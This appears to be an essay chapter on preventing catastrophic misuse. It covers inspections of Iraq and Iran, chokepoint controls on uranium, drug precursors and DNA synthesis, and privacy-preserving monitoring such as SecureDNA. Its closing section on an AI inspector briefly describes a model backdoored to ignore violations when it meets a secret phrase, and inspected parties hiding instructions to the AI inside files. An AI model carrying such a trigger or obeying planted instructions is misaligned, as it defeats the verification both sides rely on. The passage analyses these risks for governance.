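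Proving what a suspect intends is difficult. Groups leave messages and recruit people who may inform on them, but a loner who keeps quiet might leave no evidence except the preparations. Nozick also considered a principle that would limit such laws. Under this principle, if an act is harmless unless the person later makes another major decision to do wrong, the state may ban it only when it is part of a plan to do that wrong. Buying a battery would then be legal for nearly everyone, and the police would again have to find out who had a plan.

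Another approach is to ban suspicious possession, whatever the owner intends. Since 2001, US federal law has made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. This works well for things few people have a good reason to own, but extending it to glass and batteries would make almost everyone a suspect.

### What if a government refuses?

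Bostrom argues that if one malicious use of a biotechnology could kill billions, a state that refused to adopt safeguards would be a "delinquent member of the international community". The argument is fairly strong for a danger of that size. A country's privacy laws are normally its own business, but not if they let one resident kill billions of people elsewhere.

The safeguards need not include constant surveillance if a state can prevent malicious use nearly perfectly in some other way. Bostrom also says only that other states would have "ground for complaint", which is much weaker than a right to bomb.

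A mild version of this duty already exists. In Resolution 1540 (2004), the UN Security Council required all states to outlaw attempts by private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the relevant materials. The resolution did not authorize anyone to attack a state that failed to comply.

No state has gone to war to make another state watch its own citizens more closely. The most similar cases are attempts to make governments give up their own weapons programmes and prove it to inspectors. Those demands should be easier to enforce than demands to monitor citizens, because a government programme usually needs large buildings and hundreds of staff, and other states can negotiate with the government that runs it.

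### Iraq after 1991

When the Gulf War ended in 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme, its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, inspected Iraq alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Before the war, the IAEA had inspected the nuclear sites Iraq declared without discovering that Iraq was trying to enrich uranium elsewhere.

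Iraq repeatedly obstructed the UNSCOM inspectors. In September 1991, Iraqi forces kept a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team had found documents about the nuclear programme. But with sanctions and the threat of more bombing behind them, the inspectors still supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and in 1996 they had the Al Hakam anthrax factory demolished.

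In December 1998, after UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still not cooperating, the inspectors withdrew and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years before letting them back in November 2002, under threat of invasion. The inspectors had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons by March 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded anyway.

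The Iraq Survey Group, which the invading states sent to look for the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. The invasion was in effect a response to a false positive, and the war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 civilians. The threat of force seems to have helped inspectors get in during the early 1990s and again in 2002. The bombing in 1998 helped keep them out for four years, which made it much easier to believe that Iraq was rearming.

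### Iran since June 2025

Iran had much more nuclear material than Iraq, and inspectors knew where most of it was. In November 2024, the IAEA (2024) described the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz as under safeguards and regular inspection. Its board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day, starting a 12-day war that the United States later joined.

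The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). This probably greatly reduced Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but it didn't settle what would happen to the uranium Iran had already enriched. The IAEA last put that stock at 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in 2025 that this could be enough for as many as 10 bombs if Iran decided to build them (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

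Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, because a state could turn it into bomb parts within weeks. By November 2026, the IAEA had been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months. i24NEWS's *US says no Iran deal without enriched uranium handover* (2026) gives the American view that more than 900 pounds (about 410 kilograms) of it lies under the rubble of the bombed sites. Nobody outside Iran has been able to confirm that on the ground.

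Inspectors have never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told the IAEA about shortly before the war. They had planned to visit it on the day the strikes began. The Associated Press reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the strikes had not damaged, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran kept them away from the bombed sites, and *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025), delivered by Iran's representative, blamed the attacks for the situation. In February 2026, Grossi took part in talks between Iran and the United States and offered advice on verification. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The IAEA (2026)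 stopped all fieldwork in Iran that month because of the fighting. It resumed in early June with one routine inspection at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

In June 2026, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). They disagreed about inspections almost immediately. Grossi indicated that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran insisted that they could do so only after a final deal. The agreement collapsed less than a month after it was signed (Krauss, *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages*, 2026).

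In the quarter before the IAEA's board met in November, inspectors again visited only Bushehr. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pointed out that Grossi saw no technical obstacle to visiting the bombed sites. Earlier that month, Iran had told the IAEA it couldn't discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Talks have stalled over the stockpile. Iran's foreign minister is willing to negotiate about it but refuses to send it abroad, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

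Iran has a real reason to worry, though it may also be using the threats as an excuse. An enemy could use an inspector's report on where the uranium is to decide where to bomb, and Iran has told the IAEA that it fears misuse of such information. Iraq had similar grounds for suspicion, because American intelligence agencies used UNSCOM's work to spy on the Iraqi government. If states use inspectors' findings to choose targets, other governments will be less willing to let inspectors in.

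We can't know whether Iran would have built a bomb by now if nobody had attacked it. If it would have, the strikes may have been worth the loss of access. But the case suggests that outsiders would struggle to enforce near-perfect policing. Two wars have wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants and killed its leader without getting inspectors back to the bombed sites. Making a hostile government monitor millions of homes would be far harder, because a failure to watch people gives attackers nothing to bomb. They would probably have to occupy the country and do the watching themselves.

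### Can the state act against things instead of people?

Disabling a machine, revoking a licence or seizing a flask would be much better than sending armed officers after someone. Mistakes would also be easier to correct than after imprisonment, which takes time a state can't give back. If a chemist turns out to be innocent, the state can return the glassware and pay for the lost month.

Revoking a laboratory's licence will normally stop its work, because its owners have money and careers at stake and its suppliers will refuse to deal with it. This penalty can't be used against someone working secretly in a kitchen without a licence.

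Disabling equipment can delay a violation. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, seems to have wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. It killed no one, but Iran replaced the machines and went on to enrich far more uranium. In the six-month case, a similar delay could give the police plenty of time to find the group. In the three-hour case, the state could disable the weapon's parts only if it had already built remote switches into them, which is impossible for a part like a sheet of glass.

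Seizing or spoiling materials has a longer effect if they are hard to replace. If Iran's uranium had been diluted, for example, Iran would have had to enrich it again with badly damaged plants. But somebody has to reach the material first. Times of Oman's *Trump reveals he rejected 'too risky' military plan* (2026) reports that President Trump considered sending troops into Iran to take the uranium and rejected the plan as too dangerous. Al Hakam was demolished without a battle, but only because Iraq's government gave in to pressure. If the owner of a dangerous object won't hand it over, officers have to leave it there or use force against the owner.

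Governments can also use milder restraints. After the House of Lords ruling, Britain replaced detention with control orders, which could impose curfews and electronic tags and limit whom a suspect met. Over about six years the government placed 52 people under these orders, and seven of them absconded. For ordinary terrorism, that failure rate may be acceptable if it keeps suspects out of prison. But if one successful attack is fatal and the world has even 83 serious attackers, the police can miss only one in 790, whereas more than one in eight people under control orders absconded.

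## Can control of a few scarce inputs replace watching people?

Uranium is easier to keep track of than dangerous people, who can run away, hide and lie. If a weapon needs uranium, inspectors can track the metal and leave most people alone. Uranium is an example of a chokepoint, a scarce input that a forbidden activity requires and that the state can control at a few places. Controlling chokepoints has worked very well against home-made nuclear weapons and rather badly against drugs. For dangerous pathogens, its effectiveness is probably somewhere in between, and it is changing quickly.

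### What makes a good chokepoint?

A chokepoint greatly reduces the number of people the state has to check. Suppose the world has 83 would-be attackers, and they all need a machine that only a million people use. The software from the earlier example catches 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of other people. If the state uses it to scan everyone in the world, it will flag about 100,000 innocent people for each attacker. If it scans only the machine's users, it will flag 82 attackers and about 1,000 innocent people, or about 12 innocent people for each attacker.

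The software still misses one attacker in 100, which is too many if a single successful attack is fatal. But with only a million users, the state can afford to check each one properly. Spending $1,000 per user would cost $1 billion, less than a thousandth of the budget of Bostrom's Panopticon.

Four conditions determine how well this works:

- No substitute: an attacker who can't get the input has no other way to succeed.
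- Few sources: inspectors can visit ten factories every month, but not ten million kitchens.
- Traceable stock: somebody knows how much of the input already exists and where it is. This is easier if it is bulky or gives off radiation.
- Lawful users who accept checks: if millions of people want the input for ordinary purposes and resent the paperwork, the state will face mass evasion, as it did under Prohibition.

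The glass and batteries in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario fail at least the last three conditions. The materials for real nuclear weapons come close to meeting all four, and American officials noticed this within months of Hiroshima.

### International ownership of uranium

In early 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, chaired a committee on how to control them. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, did most of the committee's work, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the board's main scientific adviser. Their proposal, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

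The consultants expected a ban on atomic weapons to fail if countries ran their own uranium mines and nuclear plants and inspectors only checked on them. Making fuel for a power station involves most of the same steps as making a bomb, so the inspectors would have to judge what each government intended. Every government would also want to be ready in case its rivals cheated. The consultants also doubted that enough talented people would want careers as atomic policemen.

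*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the uranium and run the dangerous plants. Inspection is very difficult, for example, when every country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes. If only the Authority may mine it, any other mining is illegal, and nobody has to work out what the ore is for.

This was a narrow mandate with very strong enforcement, directed at materials and plants. In its letter introducing the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Acheson's committee liked that the agency would take over only the activities that threatened international security and leave other research as free as possible. The consultants accepted that the plan's sharing of knowledge and plants would end the American monopoly sooner, but they thought the monopoly would end anyway.

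President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift and certain punishment for violators, and he insisted that no country could veto that punishment in the Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned and destroyed first, and it refused to give up its veto or let foreigners run its nuclear industry. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still block them in the Security Council, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

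Acheson thought Baruch's punishment clause was useless, because no treaty could make a great power submit to punishment without a war. Dropping the clause probably wouldn't have saved the plan, though, since Stalin already had an urgent bomb programme. Uranium was physically a good chokepoint, but the two strongest countries couldn't agree on who should control it.

### How inspectors count plutonium

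The world ended up with something close to the arrangement the consultants had rejected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries run their own nuclear plants, and those without nuclear weapons let the IAEA inspect theirs. These inspections and the record-keeping behind them are called safeguards.

Material accounting, the core of the system, works like a bank audit. Inspectors take what a plant had at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what they find:

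material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For example, a plant that starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 280 should have 520 left. If inspectors find 512, then 8 kilograms are missing.

The IAEA defines a significant quantity of plutonium as eight kilograms, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a first bomb, allowing for waste. The agency also sets goals for how quickly inspectors should be able to detect the loss of a significant quantity. The standard goals depend on how much work the material would need before anyone could use it in a weapon.

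| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These definitions explain Grossi's estimate that Iran might have enough uranium for 10 bombs. If Iran's 440.9 kilograms were all 60 per cent uranium-235, they would contain about 265 kilograms of that isotope, or 10.6 significant quantities.

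The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, and pure compounds of either in one to three weeks. Both times are shorter than the one-month detection goal, so a state might have the parts for a bomb before inspectors noticed anything missing. Safeguards therefore work partly by deterrence, which is more useful against governments than against people who don't care if they are caught.

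Measurement errors can hide large losses at the largest plants. Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and its annual accounts have an error of 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms. For inspectors to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a loss, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the loss must be about 2.9 times the error, or 234 kilograms. That is 29 significant quantities. In 1994, it emerged that about 70 kilograms of plutonium had built up as dust inside the equipment of a Japanese fuel plant. Nobody had stolen it, but inspectors couldn't prove that from the accounts alone. They therefore take stock more often at such plants and also rely on seals, cameras and sensors.

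Accounting also covers only the material that inspectors know about, which is how Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme before 1991. Most countries have since accepted an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit more places and test dust for traces of undeclared work.

Safeguards are mainly meant to catch governments diverting nuclear material. Each country's own guards are responsible for preventing theft, and they have sometimes failed. In 1994, Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a car in Prague, probably stolen from Russia. That was only about a tenth of a significant quantity, but nobody had noticed the theft in time to stop the uranium from crossing several borders.

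Even so, the record is very good. Bostrom notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties and other efforts to stop their spread, and that no private group is believed ever to have had one. Lilienthal's consultants were right that some governments would cheat or stay outside the system. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. But the consultants seem to have been too pessimistic about inspection in general. IAEA safeguards cost roughly $200 million a year, and the Panopticon would cost several thousand times as much.

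### Two suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients

Drug precursors, the chemicals from which people make illegal drugs, are a much weaker chokepoint. In the mid-1990s, American methamphetamine producers mostly used ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold and asthma medicines. In May 1995, the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine.

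In *The War on Drugs* (2009), Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied the results, mostly using data from California. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by half, admissions for treatment fell by 35 per cent, and the share of arrestees testing positive fell by 55 per cent. Few drug operations have had such a large effect. But property and violent crime did not fall noticeably.

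The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and drug arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months, as producers found other suppliers.

Congress later tried to control the medicine itself. Since 2006, American pharmacies have had to keep pseudoephedrine behind the counter, check customers' identification and record each sale. Some states had already introduced similar rules. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg (2014) found that such rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent, but they found no clear fall in use of the drug. Small local laboratories closed, but large Mexican producers could supply their customers, and those producers later switched to a recipe that doesn't need pseudoephedrine.

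Precursor controls failed because producers found other suppliers and eventually a substitute. The controls also burdened the public, since millions of people with colds had to show identification. Controls might work better against someone planning a massacre, who has no customers to pay for new supply routes. But even at its most effective, the 1995 operation only roughly halved use of the drug, which would be far too little against a weapon that could kill billions. A reprieve of 18 months would also be very short unless the government used it to prepare something better.

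### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus may need its genetic material. Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialist companies, which build it from a sequence the customer sends. In 2002, scientists showed that they could make poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private companies had software to screen orders by the mid-2000s.

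To screen an order, the company uses software to compare it with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The company also checks that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate reason to order such a sequence. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department's preparedness office, recommends that everyone involved also keep records when these sequences change hands. Most orders contain nothing dangerous, so a good screening system requires very little of most customers.

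Researchers have found gaps in screening tools, and developers have since patched them. But the tools still need to improve, as The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues.

The other weakness is that not every company takes part. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group, promise to screen, but membership is voluntary, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. The same article reports that the group estimated in 2017 that its members had about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organization, aims for more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 per cent to recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to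 secure the bioscience supply chain*).

If 80 per cent of companies screened orders and nine in ten of those caught a given dangerous order, they would stop 72 per cent of such orders, assuming that buyers chose companies at random. That would be an excellent result for most crimes. But if 83 people each tried once and gave up if refused, 23 would still get their DNA. For a 90 per cent chance that none of the 23 succeeded, the police could have only about a 1 in 220 chance of missing each of them. Without screening, all 83 would get their DNA, and that chance could be only about 1 in 790. Screening would therefore let the police miss people a little under four times as often, but they would still have to stop almost everyone who got DNA.

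This calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because someone who has the DNA still has much to do before they have a working weapon. It also ignores deterrence. The police may visit a buyer whose order is flagged, so Monrad and colleagues want buyers to remain unsure which companies might let an order through.

### Who has to screen in 2026?

The United States has the strictest rules of the three main Western jurisdictions, but they have a large gap. In 2024, the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research. An executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026 and will take full effect in October 2027.

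The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a new policy that requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening tools itself. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

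Private laboratories and individuals who take no federal money are not covered. Some suppliers will probably screen all customers for convenience, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The omission is serious for a ban meant to stop lone attackers, who are unlikely to have federal grants.

Two bills in Congress would close the gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for the industry. Neither bill had passed when the new policy appeared.

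The synthetic DNA industry mostly wants these rules. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks endorsed the Senate bill, according to Senator Cotton's office. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June, leaders of DNA companies joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in calling for mandatory screening. Companies that screen have a commercial reason to support a law, since they now compete with firms that save money by not screening.

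The cost also seems modest. Several screening tools are free, including SecureDNA, which uses cryptography to keep orders private. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. That ratio is imprecise because it depends on guesses about very rare disasters, but screening would be cheap even if the benefit were much smaller.

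Britain still relies on voluntary guidance from 2024, a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). Ministers are considering a law that would require companies to check their customers and inform the authorities, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

The European Commission has proposed a Biotech Act that would go further than the British guidance. It would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for desktop synthesis machines (White & Case, *EU Biotech Act*). It was still a proposal in April (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil society groups wants to copy the rules for drug precursors and license the people who may receive dangerous sequences (EESC, 2026).

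A company in a country with no screening rules could still sell to an attacker anywhere. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules might spread without a treaty, because foreign companies will screen if they must do so to sell in the United States. This seems plausible for large exporters, but the rules would have less effect on a small company that sells only at home.

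### DNA machines on the desktop

Desktop synthesizers let laboratories make their own DNA. This is convenient for lawful researchers, but it weakens the chokepoint. A government can supervise the modest number of companies that sell DNA by mail, but if thousands of laboratories can make their own, it has to supervise the machines too.

The new American policy deals with this by building the check into the machine. Any new synthesizer that federally funded researchers buy must block jobs that an approved screening tool hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. The government can then concentrate on the few manufacturers. New York's plan for 3D printers is similar, but screening DNA is easier because software can compare a sequence with a list more reliably than it can recognize a gun part by its shape. Far fewer people own DNA synthesizers than 3D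 printers, and most synthesizer owners work in institutions that already have safety officers.

Old machines are a problem for both plans. The Chinese news article *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that the American policy doesn't cover synthesizers already in use. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back. A government could quite feasibly buy back several thousand machines if it acted soon, but this would be much harder after another decade of sales.

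### How far does Bostrom's objection hold?

Restricting materials fails if the ingredients are already widely available, as Bostrom objects, or if too many parts of the economy need them. He also expects some controls to work only temporarily.

The objection that input controls are only temporary has had little force for nuclear weapons in the eighty years since Hiroshima. That could change if someone invented a cheap way to enrich uranium in a small building, but the controls would still have lasted a long time.

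The objection is much stronger for pathogens. Gronvall notes that a dangerous pathogen can be created without making DNA from scratch, so screening fails the first condition, that there be no substitute. Desktop machines are eroding the second, that there be few sources. AI may also make new threats harder to recognize. Scientists recently used it to produce novel viruses, and Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building several layers of defence before the technology advances further. Even supporters of mandatory screening don't expect it to be enough for long. The draft U.S. Senate bill describes it as a "stopgap" while the government builds a broader system.

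Screening is still worth having. It costs little, bothers few people and would stop many careless or unskilled attackers. If it worked for ten years, that time could be very valuable, provided governments used it. But relying on screening alone would be a mistake against a pathogen that could kill billions after one release.

AI is the other danger people now discuss most. The specialized chips used to train it are a possible chokepoint, but the case for controlling them depends on how much computing power dangerous systems will need.

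Bostrom's objection is correct for inventions that nobody has foreseen. Mapping dangerous technologies in advance, as Ćirković proposes, might reveal some of them earlier, but no amount of warning would make it possible to guard glass and batteries. For the dangers already on its list, though, a government has no reason to watch everyone when it could guard plutonium instead. It has only a weak reason to watch everyone for pathogens while it still doesn't require every DNA company to check its customers.

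## Can monitoring be thorough without exposing everyone?

Even a check on DNA orders can expose secrets, because an order may reveal what drug a company is developing. Watching people at home would expose far more. At airports, sniffer dogs can check every bag for explosives without anyone learning what else is inside. A monitoring system that worked like this for a short list of forbidden acts could watch everyone while exposing very few people. Cryptographers have come close to building one for DNA orders. Monitoring ordinary life this way is much harder, and hiding the data would not solve some of the worst problems of Bostrom's Panopticon.

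### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes a general aim called structured transparency. A system achieves it to the extent that it enforces rules, chosen in advance, about who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. In a secret ballot, for example, everyone learns the total but not how their neighbours voted.

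Ordinary monitoring usually reveals too much, and Trask and colleagues attribute this to three problems. Anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else (the copy problem). Useful facts often come with irrelevant ones, so someone who shows a driving licence to prove their age also reveals their address (the bundling problem). An auditor who checks that the watchers behave must normally see what they see, and so becomes another watcher (the recursive oversight problem). The Panopticon has all three problems, since it uploads video of people's whole lives and employs supervisors to watch the officers who view the footage.

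Structured transparency has five parts, which a check on DNA orders can illustrate:

- Input privacy: whoever does the checking can't read the order.
- Output privacy: nobody can work out the rest of the order from the result.
- Input verification: the checker can confirm that the order is genuine, and that the company isn't submitting one sequence and making another.
- Output verification: the company can confirm that the checker really compared the whole order with the current list.
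- Flow governance: the people affected have some guarantee about who can change the rules, including the list.

Privacy and verification normally conflict. For example, a tax auditor has to read the accounts to find fraud. Several cryptographic tools greatly reduce this conflict.

### Computing with data nobody can read

A company could check whether an item is on a secret list by using a hash, a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, to turn the item into a tag and comparing it with the tags of the listed items. But anyone with the tags can work out the items behind them by hashing every possible item and looking for matches. There are about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ DNA sequences of 30 letters, and a thousand machines each trying 10 billion a second would hash them all in about 32 hours.

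Private matching prevents this by computing the tag with a secret key held by someone who never sees the item. In a toy version, everyone divides by 23 after each calculation and keeps only the remainder. The key is 5, so an item's tag is its fifth power. The company wants to check item 4.

1. The company picks a secret random power, say 3, and uses it to disguise the item: 4³ = 64, which leaves 18.
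2. The key-holder raises 18 to the fifth power, which leaves 3, and sends back the 3. It can't tell what the item was, because any other item would also give 18 with the right random power.
3. The company removes the disguise by raising 3 to the fourth power, which gives 81 and leaves 12. This undoes the cubing because 3 × 4 = 12, and in this toy system the twelfth power of an item is the item itself.
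4. The company sends 12 to the list-keeper, who has only the tags 8 and 12, and learns that there is a match.

The tag is correct, since 4⁵ = 1,024, which also leaves a remainder of 12. But the company never learned the key, so it can't test other items without asking the key-holder, who can limit the number of requests. Real systems use numbers far too large for anyone to find the key by trial and error.

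Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate something from their combined data while keeping their own data private. Suppose three laboratories want to know how many vials of a pathogen they have lost in total, but none wants to reveal its own losses. Each laboratory splits its number into three random numbers whose sum has the same last two digits as the original. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other laboratories.

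| Vials lost | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 | 47 | 80 | 75 |
| B: 0 | 13 | 58 | 29 |
| C: 1 | 66 | 91 | 44 |
| Sum, ignoring hundreds | 26 | 29 | 48 |

The laboratories announce only the sums in the last row. These add up to 103, so three vials are missing. Nobody has seen anyone else's number, but A knows that it lost two vials and can work out that the other two laboratories lost one between them. Better encryption wouldn't prevent this, because A needs only the total and its own number. Adding random noise to the total would, which is fine for health statistics but a bad idea if one missing vial could start a pandemic. The method also doesn't stop a laboratory from lying about its losses.

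A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a government wants to prove to an inspector that two closed cups contain the same number of marbles, without revealing that the number is 30. It prepares two closed buckets with 70 marbles in each. The inspector decides at random which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. If the cups had held 30 and 20, the government could have put 70 and 80 in the buckets, but there would have been a one-in-two chance that the inspector paired them differently and found unequal totals. A government that cheated for ten rounds, with fresh marbles each time, would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping detection. Glaser, Barak and Goldston applied the same principle to disarmament in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), so that inspectors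 could confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design.

Finally, a court could lock a record with a key that no single official holds. Suppose the key is 7. The court draws the line y = 7 + 4x and gives a judge the point (1, 11), a parliamentary committee the point (2, 15) and a privacy regulator the point (3, 19). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis. A single holder can't work out the key, because lines through one point can cross the axis anywhere. To require all three, the court can use a parabola instead. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this method in 1979.

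### How SecureDNA checks an order

Shamir also helped to design SecureDNA, one of the free tools for screening DNA orders. It combines private matching with a split key. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. Software at the DNA company cuts the order into short overlapping pieces. It disguises each piece, has a group of key servers tag it, removes the disguise and sends the tag to a database of tagged hazards. The database returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", usually faster than a web page loads.

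| Party | What it learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Whether the order passed, and which parts match publicly known hazards | The rest of the list |
| DNA company | The order, which it has to make, and whether it matches | The rest of the list |
| Key servers | How many pieces they tagged | The order or the list |
| List-keeper | The order's length, whether it shares pieces with other orders, and which tags match | The sequences behind the tags |
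| Scientist who adds a hazard | That hazard | Customers' orders and, optionally, other scientists' additions |

By design, nobody has a readable copy of the whole list. Baum and colleagues want this because a public list of the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic would also help attackers. Much of the list is already known, including the pathogens on several countries' export-control lists and every virus known to make people ill. The secrecy mainly hides newly discovered threats and which mutations the system would catch.

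Anyone who stole the whole key could tag every possible piece and so read both the orders and the list. The designers therefore split the key among several servers. In their example, three of five servers must cooperate to tag anything, and the servers replace their shares of the key perhaps every two weeks. A thief would have to break into three servers before the shares were replaced. If each server had an independent 1 per cent chance of a break-in in any two-week period, this would happen in about one period in 100,000. But a flaw in shared software, or one government with power over several servers, could make such a theft much more likely.

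Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. More than 99 per cent of the sequences passed, and every gene that the system would have refused was closely related to the hazard it matched. They estimate that it would initially refuse fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. Many of those would come from legitimate laboratories, which could show a certificate and get their DNA. Central servers with about $50,000 of hardware could screen all the world's DNA synthesis for five years. Companies would also need their own computers, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the Panopticon's cost.

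This is a very good result, though SecureDNA has advantages that a freedom tag wouldn't. An order is already a string of letters, so software can compare it exactly with other strings. A company that wants to obey the rules can then enforce the ban by refusing an order. Software can't force an unwilling company to run the check, so screening still needs a law.

### An inspector that forgets

Recognizing that someone is assembling a weapon in a garage requires interpreting what they are doing, and a list of sequences is no help with that. An AI system could do the interpreting without a person ever seeing the data. It would read everything, report only violations, and then have its memory wiped.

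This idea is especially attractive for inspections between rivals. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want countries to build the capacity to monitor dangerous AI development and halt it if necessary. Inspectors would then have access to valuable commercial and military secrets. Human inspectors can't forget what they have seen, and they may pass it on, as happened in Iraq.

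Before relying on such an inspector, both sides would need proof that the AI running in the building was the one they had agreed on, and that nobody had trained it to ignore one side's violations. The second is very hard to prove, because a model can behave perfectly in every test and still respond to a secret phrase that the testers never tried. Both sides would also need to know that the AI was receiving genuine and complete records, since the inspected side might give it fake files or hide instructions to it inside real ones.

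The reports could reveal private information. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one person in a million, so the agreement would have to limit how many questions anyone could ask and how long the answers could be. Wiping the AI's memory also achieves little if a camera or a network cable has already sent a copy somewhere else.

A complete wipe would also destroy evidence. Someone the AI wrongly accused would want the record to prove their innocence, and investigators would want it after an attack that the AI missed. The operators could keep an encrypted copy and split the key between a court and a regulator, but someone could steal that copy, or a later government could demand it.

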